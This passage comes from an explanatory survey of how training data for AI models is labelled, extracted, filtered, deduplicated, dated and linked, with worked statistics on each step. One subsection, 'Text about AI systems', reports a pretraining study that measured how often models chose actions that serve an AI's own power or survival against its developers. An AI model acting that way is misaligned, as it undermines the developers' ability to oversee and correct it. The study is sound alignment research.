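| Quantity, with the type of count | 0.29 |
| The same, with the object counted | 0.17 |
| The same, with the place as well | 0.07 |

The facts in the last rows have several parts. Two programs may both extract the number 12 from an article, but one may record it as arrests and the other as injuries, or they may assign it to different towns. A larger list of places raised the share of GDELT's places that the program could have recognised from 89.5% to 97.1%, but F1 for places stayed at 0.65.

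Klimin describes these figures as agreement rather than accuracy, since either program may be right when they differ. The web pages may also have changed since GDELT processed them. In articles whose title and length still matched, F1 rose to 0.75 for people and 0.48 for organisations, so changed text probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Klimin tried 577,221 addresses, and more than half no longer returned usable text. GDELT's rows for those articles remain in the archive, but nobody can now check them against the pages.

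The Cline Center at the University of Illinois has developed a more systematic way to test such data, called the "total error" framework. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (Hürriyetoğlu, Tanev and colleagues, 2022) includes the abstract of a talk about it by the social scientists Scott Althaus and Craig Jenkins. The framework lists 19 types of error that can affect event data. Researchers who follow it define what ideal data would look like, give competing programs exactly the same articles, and use suitable measures of agreement. They also validate the human coding that serves as the standard, which most projects take for granted. Without identical input, researchers cannot tell whether two databases differ because of their software or their sources. The comparison of GDELT with ICEWS did not meet this requirement, as each had its own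 collection of news. Althaus and Jenkins also claim that a new automatic coder from the Cline Center is far more valid than two established ones, but the abstract contains no figures.

Large language models could remove some of these errors, since they can process a whole article and would often recognise that the September strike was a past event. Little evidence so far shows how much better the resulting databases are. K-N-GDELT, a proposed successor to GDELT that Kohlhepp described in December 2025, combines dictionaries with language models. According to Klimin, the report on it includes no quantitative evaluation of accuracy, so its claim of better extraction is untested. Reading each article more accurately would also not solve the problem of duplicates. The magazine's sentence about "this week" is coded correctly when taken alone, and only a comparison with the other articles shows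 that it refers to Tuesday's march.

### Relations from lists of known facts

Developers also want to extract lasting relations, such as where a person was born or which company owns another. Labelling example sentences by hand is slow, and there are thousands of relations. *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction without Labeled Data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) replaced the annotators with Freebase, a large public database of facts such as "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw". A program searched Wikipedia for sentences that name both entities in an entry and treated them as examples of the relation. A classifier then learned which words and grammatical patterns go with each relation. It extracted 10,000 new facts across 102 relations, and about two thirds of those facts were correct.

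The method assumes that any sentence mentioning two related entities is likely to express their relation. It would therefore count both "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie returned to Warsaw in 1932" as examples of a birthplace, although only the first states one. If the database is missing the entry for a fact, a sentence that plainly states that fact can also end up among the examples of unrelated pairs.

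Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often the assumption fails. They matched Freebase with *New York Times* articles and read a sample of the sentences for three relations. About 31% of the sentences did not express the relation. The rate was lower for Wikipedia, the source of much of Freebase.

These errors do not cancel out, because people often return to, work in or die in the city where they were born. If 30% of the sentences in which a person "returned to" a city name that person's birthplace, a model will learn that "returned to" indicates a birthplace with probability 0.3, even though the phrase never says where someone was born.

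Riedel and colleagues replaced the assumption with a weaker one: at least one of the sentences that name a pair expresses the relation, and the model has to work out which. If each sentence failed independently with a probability of 0.31, the chance that none of three sentences expressed the relation would be 0.31³, or 3%. For a pair with a single sentence it would still be 31%, so the weaker assumption helps least with people and places that seldom appear in the news. (Real failures are not independent either, because newspapers copy each other.)

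### Labels from radiologists' reports

Large collections of chest X-rays get their labels in a similar way. ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, contains 112,120 images. Its labels come from reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care, not from a new review of each image. Software searched the reports for 14 kinds of finding, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. It ignored findings that the radiologist had ruled out ("no evidence of pneumonia") and marked a finding as absent if the report did not mention it.

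The path from the patient to the label has several steps, and each can lose information:

- **From disease to image.** Early pneumonia may not be visible. When the image does show a white patch in the lung, the patch can be infection, blood or fluid, and the doctor needs the symptoms to decide.
- **From image to report.** The radiologist is answering another doctor's question. A report may read "no change since yesterday" and not repeat a finding that everyone on the ward knows about. It may also mention pneumonia because the referral did.
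- **From report to label.** The software can miss an unusual phrase or a negation, and it has to turn "cannot exclude pneumonia" into a yes or a no. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) kept a separate label for uncertain findings in *CheXpert*, a later collection from Stanford.

Developers usually test such software by comparing its labels with what a person finds in the same reports. This checks only the last step, from report to label. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the "pneumonia" labels match the report, the image supports 85% of those reports, and 80% of the patients with such images have pneumonia. The test result will be 95%, but only about 65% of the labels will be right about the patient (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80, ignoring errors that happen to cancel).

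In *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2020) reviewed about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a collection of bone X-rays. For most findings in ChestX-ray14, the share of positive labels that the images supported was 10% to 30% lower than the accuracy given in the dataset's documentation. Both figures can be correct, because the documentation compared labels with reports and Oakden-Rayner compared them with images. A model that learns from the images can only use what is visible in them, so the lower figure is more relevant for training. But it is based on one radiologist's judgement, made without the patients' histories, and another radiologist might have disagreed on some images.

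### When annotators disagree

Every check so far has treated a human reading as the truth. Chew and colleagues, whose division of labelling error into parts from the item, the annotator and the situation appeared in the first section, also ask what happens if there isn't a single right answer. Whether a remark is offensive may depend on who hears it. They therefore allow each annotator a truth of their own:

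μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where μ_j is the shared reading of item j and δ_ij is annotator i's stable departure from it. Errors of measurement come on top, because people also fail to give the answer that they themselves would defend.

One has to ask the same annotators again to tell whether they read an item differently or made a mistake. Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

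For the same labels, whether error rates vary more between items or between annotators depends on which of the two definitions of truth is used. If the consensus is the truth, error rates vary more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). If an error is a label that its own author later rejects, error rates hardly vary between items (0.05) but vary a great deal between annotators (1.19). Annotators departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous sentences, but they took back fewer of their labels on those sentences.

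In Chew and colleagues' model, a typical annotator's probability of mislabelling an item rises from about 6% to about 35%, or roughly sixfold, when the item is ambiguous. They describe ambiguous items as about nine times more likely to be mislabelled, but nine is the ratio of the odds. They also derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which accounts for some of the association.

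Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a shared one, but the evidence is mixed. If so, by their own criterion, the variance between label writers, and between particular pairs of writer and judge, should be much larger than the variance between items. The variance was 0.02 between writers and 0.23 between pairs, compared with 0.94 between items. Only the variance between judges was larger, at 1.16, and that may just mean that some judges were stricter than others. With four annotators, any estimate of how much people differ is very uncertain. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a bad habit or had the same training.

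If three out of four annotators say that one sentence follows from another, a training file with only the majority label contains a 1, and a model that fits it well will predict a probability close to 1. A file with all four labels trains the model towards 0.75, which is a better target if the fourth annotator read the sentence differently, but a worse one if the fourth was tired. Chew and colleagues recommend clearer items and instructions when annotators disagree because an item is unclear. If the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, they recommend keeping the separate labels and recording who gave them.

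Both remedies require several labels per item and some repeated labels from the same person, which most projects do not collect. In the check of GDELT's accuracy, Hong and colleagues gave each of three readers a different 400 of the 1,200 records. Their figure of about 55% therefore reflects both GDELT's errors and the readers' errors. A second reading of even a hundred records would have given some idea of the readers' share.

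## How web text is extracted, filtered, deduplicated and dated

Language models learn from the text itself, so their developers do not have to code articles into rows. But before crawled text reaches the training mix, programs extract the words from each page, discard poor pages and remove duplicates, and the developers then decide how much of each source to use. Some kinds of text survive each step more often than others, and the survival rates multiply. If forum posts survive each of three steps half as often as news articles, the ratio of forum posts to news falls to an eighth of what it was in the crawl.

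### From web page to text

A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Most of that code is for menus, advertisements and layout. An *extractor* is a program meant to keep the main text and drop the rest. Several of the largest open corpora use a single extractor for every page, usually Resiliparse, Trafilatura or jusText, all of which follow hand-written rules.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same Common Crawl pages, then filtered and deduplicated each version the way the open corpus DCLM-Baseline does. Only 39% of the pages that survived in at least one version survived in more than one. Yet models trained on the three versions scored similarly on standard language tests, so a developer who looked only at the scores would not notice that the corpora contained largely different pages.

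Part of the difference is accidental. If two pages are near-copies, deduplication may keep the first in one version and the second in another, and the comparison then counts them as different pages. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the amount of text fell by just 7–8% when Li and colleagues pooled the three versions and removed duplicates again. The pool held up to 71% more text than the Resiliparse version alone, partly because two of the extractors had a looser quality threshold. With equal thresholds, the gain was about 46%.

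The choice of extractor matters most for tables. jusText generally removes them. Trafilatura rewrites them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, but sometimes loses the contents of cells. Resiliparse separates the cells with spaces and occasionally runs columns together. Li and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura, 1.6% for jusText and 1.1% for a model trained without these pages.

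Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, had reached the opposite verdict on Resiliparse. They compared extracted tables with versions that people had prepared, using the measure

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one table's structure into the other's) / (size of the larger structure).

Resiliparse scored 0.02, Trafilatura 0.34 and MinerU-HTML, Ma and colleagues' own extractor, 0.74. The disagreement probably arises because this measure needs marked rows and columns. Resiliparse only puts spaces between entries, but a model can still learn from the right words and numbers in the right order. Good formatting is a proxy for usefulness in training, and here it ranked two extractors in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues also trained small models on the same two crawls, extracted once with each of MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura. Average accuracy over 13 tests was 50.8% with MinerU-HTML and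 49.7% with Trafilatura.

Extractors also work better on some kinds of page than others. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared the output of 13 systems with reference texts, using the F1 measure from the previous section, computed over words. The table shows the results for three of the systems on 1,215 of the pages.

| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | MinerU-HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
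| Documentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Forum | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Listing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Many extraction rules discard anything marked as a comment, which works for a newspaper article but deletes the content of a forum. A corpus built this way may keep a journalist's account of a medicine's side effects almost word for word but lose half of what patients wrote about them. A language model wrote the first drafts of Foley's reference texts, and they may be less reliable for complicated pages than for articles, which would exaggerate the gap between the two.

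### Which pages count as good

The simplest filters are rules about the form of the text. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the rules used to build FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, including ones that discard a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules remove menus and spam, but they would also remove many song lyrics, which have short lines, repeated choruses and little punctuation.

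Most developers add a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores every page. For FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection from FineWeb, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and the developers trained a classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the DCLM-Baseline classifier as learning to distinguish examples of instructions and answers, which count as good, from ordinary web pages, which count as bad. DCLM-Baseline keeps roughly the top-scoring tenth.

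What such a classifier rewards follows from the formula for learned frequencies in the first section. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of good and ordinary examples, and let a be the share of some kind of text among the good ones and b its share among the ordinary ones. The score tends towards

a / (a + b).

A kind of text that makes up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web scores 0.67. A kind that is twenty times rarer among the good examples, at 0.1%, scores 0.91 if it makes up only 0.01% of the web. Chatty first-person writing that makes up 1% of the good examples and 5% of the web would score 0.17, however truthful it was. The score therefore depends on how rare a kind of text is on the web as well as how common it is among the good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found evidence of this in practice. Such filters improved test results mainly by removing bad pages,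 and models trained on the filtered pages sometimes did better than models trained on the good examples themselves.

Quality in this sense is again a proxy, and a change of style alone can raise it. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it past the filter. Some developers define quality even more narrowly. *FLUX* (2026) uses a classifier that scores pages by their similarity to questions from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. This puts pages on subjects that no benchmark covers at a disadvantage, and higher scores on those benchmarks cannot show what the corpus has lost as a result.

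The choice of good examples also affects whose writing is kept. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues had earlier found that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users tended to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues examined African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open corpora. They also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans.

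Their counts for C4, an older corpus made from one Common Crawl release, isolate the effect of a single rule, which deletes every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities and similar terms. The rule reduced the corpus from 395 million to 365 million documents, a loss of about 8%, while the number that an automatic classifier identified as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The educational filter used to make FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb removed such documents even more disproportionately. They make up an estimated 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so the filter kept them at about a thirtieth of the rate for other documents.

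These figures are unreliable because the classifier is often wrong. When three native speakers checked more than a thousand of the C4 texts, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of them at every level of the classifier's confidence, and in only 23% at the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which should be filtered out. Some of the genuine-looking texts were hip-hop lyrics and others came from companies' social media accounts, so a model trained on C4 would learn this variety of English partly from performers and corporate marketing.

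A quality classifier may fail altogether in languages with fewer good examples to train on. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) tested quality classifiers for Arabic against human judgements. On one set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but identified none of the good pages. This can happen when good pages are rare. If 95 of 100 pages are poor, a classifier that rejects every page is 95% accurate.

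One remedy is to delete less. For its XS.2 model, the company Poolside removed only the 25.8% of web documents that it was confident were noise, and used quality scores to decide how often to sample the rest. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that this recovered about 34% of the high-quality documents that the company's earlier filters had discarded, though the company's own scoring determined which documents counted as high quality. *ReScraper* (2026) instead deletes noise within pages and uses a language model to rewrite pages that are worthless as they stand but seem educational, so a model trained on the rewritten pages learns wording that is not the original author's.

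### What happens to copies

The same text often appears on many sites, and developers usually remove most of the copies. *Exact* deduplication is simple: the program computes a short code, or hash, from each document and keeps one document per code. A single changed character produces a different code, so developers also look for near-duplicates. *FOLD* (2026) describes the usual method, which treats each document as the set of all the sequences of, typically, three to five words that it contains. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their similarity is

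J = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B or both).

Computing J for every pair among billions of documents would take too long. A technique called MinHash avoids this by assigning a random number to every word sequence and recording only the smallest number in each document. That smallest number is equally likely to belong to any sequence in either document, and the two documents share it exactly when it belongs to a sequence in both. The probability of a match is therefore J. The program repeats this with many random assignments, arranges the results in groups, and compares two documents only if they match throughout at least one group. With, say, 14 groups of 8, the probability of finding a pair is

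1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴,

which is 92% for J = 0.8 but 5% for J = 0.5.

Small edits lower J disproportionately because each changed word affects every sequence that contains it. Suppose 20 scattered words change on a page of 500 words. With sequences of five words, each version has 496 sequences, and up to 100 of them differ. If all 100 differ, J is 396 / 596, or 0.66, and the chance of detection is about 42%, so more often than not both versions stay in the corpus even though they agree in 96% of their words. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports this problem in a current pipeline, where copies of a page crawled before and after small updates can be too different for near-duplicate matching to find.

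When a program finds a pair of near-duplicates, it has to follow a rule for which to keep. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks candidate pairs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate them, then removes the lower-ranked document. The ranking is based on source priority, quality and a tie-breaking rule. If the older version of a page comes from the preferred source, the pipeline removes the updated version.

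The number of copies of a text contains information, just as the number of mentions of a news event does. To test whether this information matters, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compares models, each trained on 138 billion tokens selected in a different way from DCLM-Baseline. That dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens and still contains many duplicates.

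| How they selected the documents | Average score on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop all copies of a text together | 34.1 |
| Remove duplicates everywhere, then draw at random | 41.7 |
| Draw at random | 44.4 |
| Keep one copy of texts with at least 7 duplicates | 45.8 |

A random draw of 3.6% of the documents contains few duplicates, but a text with ten copies has a 31% chance of being in it at least once (1 − 0.964¹⁰), compared with 3.6% for a text with one. Removing the duplicates first makes the chances equal, and the score falls by 2.7 points. The last row discards over 96% of the documents and still gives a better result than drawing at random. Copies are thus a useful sign of quality, while training on all of them does harm, as the first row indicates. ("Quality" here means higher test scores. A popular falsehood has many copies too.)

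Several developers now keep a record of how many copies a document had after deleting the duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025) records the size of each group of duplicates and uses it to decide how often to repeat the document that is kept. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) distinguishes the number of crawls in which a text appears, a sign that it has lasted, from the number of websites that carry it. Poolside removes duplicates only within each crawl, arguing that pages found in several crawls more often contain relevant facts, but it gives no figures for this.

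Even perfect deduplication would leave one record per distinct text, not one per event. A flood would appear once in the corpus if fifty newspapers printed the same agency report of it, while a film premiere would appear fifty times if fifty bloggers each described it in their own words.

### Which year the corpus describes

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model, the date when they stopped collecting its training text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge can be years behind this date.

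They collected the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how familiar each version was to a range of models with known training data. Their measure was *perplexity*. If a model gives the words that actually occur in a text of n words the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, each time based on the words before, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

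A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexity over the pages for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, and called the month with the lowest average the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

The method worked as expected for models trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020. Their perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia that the Pile's developers had included and counted three times. But the RedPajama model's perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019, even though its training data include a complete copy from March 2023. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other websites republish its pages, so the FalconRW model's perplexity still had a minimum around January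 2020.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. First, a new crawl contains a lot of old text, because websites keep old pages and other people's copies of Wikipedia go out of date. Second, deduplication fails to remove the old versions. C4 still contained documents that differed only in spaces and line breaks, and RedPajama contained exact copies. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. A comparison between two editions of the Pythia model supports this account. The standard edition, trained on the Pile with its triple-counted Wikipedia, has a sharp minimum in March 2020, while the edition trained on a deduplicated Pile has an earlier, less distinct one.

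Perplexity shows which version of a page a model predicts best, which may not be the version it relies on to answer questions. The most-edited pages are also unusual, since a page on a medieval abbey may hardly change in seven years. The models are old, but both causes persist in newer pipelines. *CuraWeb* describes the same failure to match updated pages, and Poolside deduplicates within each crawl, deliberately keeping text that recurs between crawls. How far the effective cutoffs of current models lag depends on how strongly their developers favour recent text, so it cannot be determined from the pipelines alone.

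The same formula gives the effect of old versions on a particular fact. Suppose the corpus contains five versions of a town's page, identical except that four name the former mayor and one names the current mayor. After the words "The mayor is", training pushes the model towards a probability of 80% for the former mayor. Including the newest version three times, as the Pile does with Wikipedia, would lower this to 57% (4 of 7). The problem is worst for a fact that changed last month after staying the same for a decade. It is smaller for a fact that changes every year, because the old copies are spread over several outdated values.

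If every document began with its date, the source D would become part of the input X. The average over sources would no longer apply, and the model could in principle learn a separate answer for each year. A web address would help less in this example, because all five versions may have the same one. Even with dated documents, someone who asks for the mayor without giving a date may get the mixture again, because nothing in the input separates the versions. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a real model will learn to use the date label.

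### Text about AI systems

Decisions about a corpus can influence how a model acts as well as what it knows. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that has to continue a text about an AI assistant may draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each:

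- The first model had ordinary web text.
- For the second, a list of blocked terms removed text about AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. This covered 9.3% of the main training data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.
- The third had ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- The fourth had ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations.

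The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. They had generated documents about situations similar to those in the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 based on textbooks.

| Misaligned choices (%) | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
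| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and the effect also appeared in the textbook scenarios, where the bad examples made no difference. All four models then went through the same *post-training*, the later stage that trains a model to answer as a helpful and safe assistant. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained with good examples made the misaligned choice in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that has already appeared in a model's training data.

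Most of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added good examples only in the last tenth of the basic training. The order of the text therefore seems to matter, a factor the simple formula for frequencies leaves out. This result does not establish whether late documents about a mayor would override earlier ones in the same way. The additions lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

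A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% or 51% is weak evidence of a bad disposition. Those models may have had little basis for choosing. The low figures are more informative, but those models had seen an average of about 2,800 documents explaining the right choice for each article scenario. The textbook scenarios are a fairer test, though they have the same format and cover related dangers. Choosing between two described actions is also easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. Each model in each condition took roughly 20,000 hours of processor time. The published error bars cover variation between eight wordings of the prompt, but not how much the results might change if someone trained the same model again.

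## How records and codes from different systems are matched

To train on records from two hospitals, a developer first has to load both files into one program. If the formats are compatible, the files have *syntactic interoperability*. They have *semantic interoperability* only if the same entry also means the same thing in both files, which a program can rarely check.

Suppose two clinics each send a table with the patient, the date and the body temperature. One records a fever as 38.2 and the other, which uses Fahrenheit, as 100.8. Both columns contain numbers, so the tables load together without an error. Anyone who plots the temperatures will see two separate clusters and probably guess why. Mismatched dates are harder to catch. If one clinic writes the day first and the other writes the month first, a program that assumes one order will reject 221 of the 365 dates in a year when they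 are written in the other order, because they would need a month above 12. It will accept another 132 but read each as the wrong day without raising an error.

A plot is even less likely to show that two records belong to the same patient or that two diagnosis codes stand for different diseases.

### Which records belong to the same person

*Record linkage* means deciding which records in different datasets refer to the same entity. This is easy if both datasets contain a reliable identity number. Otherwise, a program has to compare names, dates of birth and addresses, which people misspell, change and share. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) reviews the usual method, which comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter.

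The method needs two probabilities for each field. The probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person is m, and the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people is u. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Here is one pair, with invented but plausible values:

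| Field | m | u | Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | agrees | log₂(0.90/0.01) = 6.5 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.50 | agrees | log₂(0.98/0.50) = 1.0 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.02 | disagrees | log₂(0.20/0.98) = −2.3 |
| Total | | | | 5.2 |

Each point doubles the odds that the records belong together, so a score of 5.2 multiplies them by about 36. The resulting probability also depends on the starting odds. If each file lists the same 1,000 people, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are true matches, so the odds for a random pair are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 36 gives a probability of 3.5%. If the dates of birth also agreed, with m at 0.97 and u at 1 in 25,000, the score would rise by 14.6 points and the probability would rise to 99.9%.

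The program links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and leaves the pairs in between for a person to check. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs to check by hand. If some pairs have a known status, developers can estimate m and u by counting how often each field agrees, as *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) does. Otherwise, a program can estimate them by treating all the pairs as a mixture of matches and non-matches.

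Adding up the weights is correct only if the fields agree or disagree independently of each other, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Brothers break this assumption because they usually share a surname and often a postcode. Among non-matching pairs, these two fields therefore agree together more often than the product of their u values implies, and the total weight overstates the evidence that two brothers are one person.

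### What false links do to the results

Suppose one file records how much people exercise (X), another records their blood pressure (Y), and a share λ of the links joins a person to somebody else at random. A regression estimates the slope as Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The random links contribute no covariance on average, so

estimated slope = (1 − λ) × true slope.

If 16% of the links between records are false, a regression slope whose true value is 1 is estimated as 0.84. According to *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020), statisticians have known about this effect since a 1965 paper by Neter.

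A model that predicts a yes-or-no label has the same problem. It learns (1 − λ) × p(x) + λ × the average rate, which pulls every prediction towards the average. If λ is 16% and the average risk is 5%, a patient whose true risk is 50% gets a prediction of about 43%.

False links are rarely random, however. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give a more general formula, which holds if X has the same mean and variance in both groups:

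estimated slope = (1 − λ) × slope among true links + λ × slope among false links.

A program confuses people because they share an age, sex or occupation. If these traits are also related to X and Y, the slope among false links may not be zero, and correcting the slope by dividing it by 1 − λ would give the wrong answer.

Robach and colleagues tested their software on an Italian household survey in which they could check the links. In the region of Emilia-Romagna, 1,479 people took part in 2012 and 1,524 in 2014, including 898 who took part in both years. The program compared birth year, sex, marital status, region of birth and occupation, but had no names. At a fairly strict threshold, it made 282 links, of which 16% were false, and found about a quarter of the true links. The false share estimated from the program's scores was only 2%. Robach and colleagues expected such a bias because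 the model assumes that the fields are independent, but occupation is related to sex. They also estimated the false share by adding invented people to one file and counting how many the program linked to somebody in the other. This gave 10%, which was closer but still too low.

An even stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. The researchers used the survey to relate the retirement age people expected in 2014 to the age they had expected in 2012. A low threshold distorted the slope by including false links, while a threshold of 0.99 distorted it because the people who could still be linked were unusual.

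The size of the files also affects accuracy. For all of Italy, with about 20,000 people in each wave, 57% of the program's links were false at its default threshold. Comparing only people in the same region reduced this to 31%, but the program also found fewer of the true links (28% instead of 39%). Hospital files usually contain names or identity numbers, so a hospital would probably see a much lower share of false links.

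### Whom linkage misses

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rules that England then used to link each patient's hospital records. Two records had to agree on sex, date of birth and one of the following: the National Health Service (NHS) number, the hospital's own patient number together with the postcode, or the postcode alone if the NHS numbers did not conflict. The researchers applied these rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales. Staff there had already matched the patients using more information, including names, and checked doubtful cases by hand.

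The rules wrongly joined 0.2% of the records that did not belong together, but they missed 4.1% of those that did. As a result, the calculated readmission rate was 3.8% too low. After adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for White children, and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues warn that the error rate may be higher in ordinary hospital data, which contain more mistakes.

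A missed match turns one child with two admissions into two children with one each. The label then captures a smaller share of real readmissions (s in the notation of the first section) for Black children than for White children. A model that predicts readmission from these records would underestimate the risk more for Black children.

Results from other studies are less uniform. *Data Linkage* reviews 14 studies that compared ethnic groups. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, mothers born in Australia had the lower rates, because more of them used private hospitals that did not have their full names. Differences between places or hospitals were more consistent, appearing in 13 of the 14 studies that looked for them. This suggests that much of the gap between groups comes from differences in how well the places that treat them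 keep records.

A more recent test supports this explanation but can't settle it. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared the output of a Fellegi-Sunter program with reviewers' judgements of 62,000 pairs of records from databases in Indiana. The program did worse where more values were missing or contradictory, particularly in newborn screening and a national file of deaths. The lowest share of true matches it found for any racial group was 85% according to the abstract but 58% according to the results. Both figures may overstate the program's accuracy, because a pair counted towards a racial group only if both records gave the same race.

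A missing link can also be correct. In *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records*, 17.5% of young mental health patients in South London had no match in the national data on school absence. Some of them probably attended independent schools, which would explain why they had no match. But an analyst who sees only the merged table can't tell these children from those whose match failed because their postcode was out of date. The problem is worse with a register of deaths or cancers, because datasets often treat everyone without a match as alive or healthy.

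### From a billing code to a shared vocabulary

Even when records are matched to the right patient, they may code diagnoses differently. American hospitals used the ICD-9-CM classification for billing until October 2015 and ICD-10-CM after that, and other countries use other systems. To search all the records at once, researchers often convert them to OMOP, a common data model from the research network OHDSI. OMOP uses SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, for diagnoses.

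In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018) give an example of this conversion. The billing code 410.00 stands for "acute myocardial infarction of anterolateral wall, episode of care unspecified". The matching SNOMED code includes the heart attack and the part of the heart but omits the phrase about the episode of care. The omission probably matters little to a study of heart attacks, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to distinguish a first hospital stay from later treatment. OMOP also stores the original code, so only people who search the converted column lose the detail.

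Other codes have no single equivalent. *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program* gives the example of V37.0, a code for multiple births in which some babies lived and others were stillborn. It maps to three SNOMED codes, for a multiple birth, a live birth and a stillbirth. A search for live births will then return records whose original code describes a multiple birth.

Several codes can also become one. A definition of attention deficit disorder that Hripcsak and colleagues tested includes the billing code 314.0 but excludes the more specific 314.00. Both map to the same SNOMED code, so a search of the converted data can only include both or neither. About 2.0% of ICD-10-CM codes and 1.7% of ICD-9-CM codes had no standard SNOMED equivalent in OHDSI's maps, based on the counts in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*. The share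 of patients affected may differ, depending on how often doctors use those codes.

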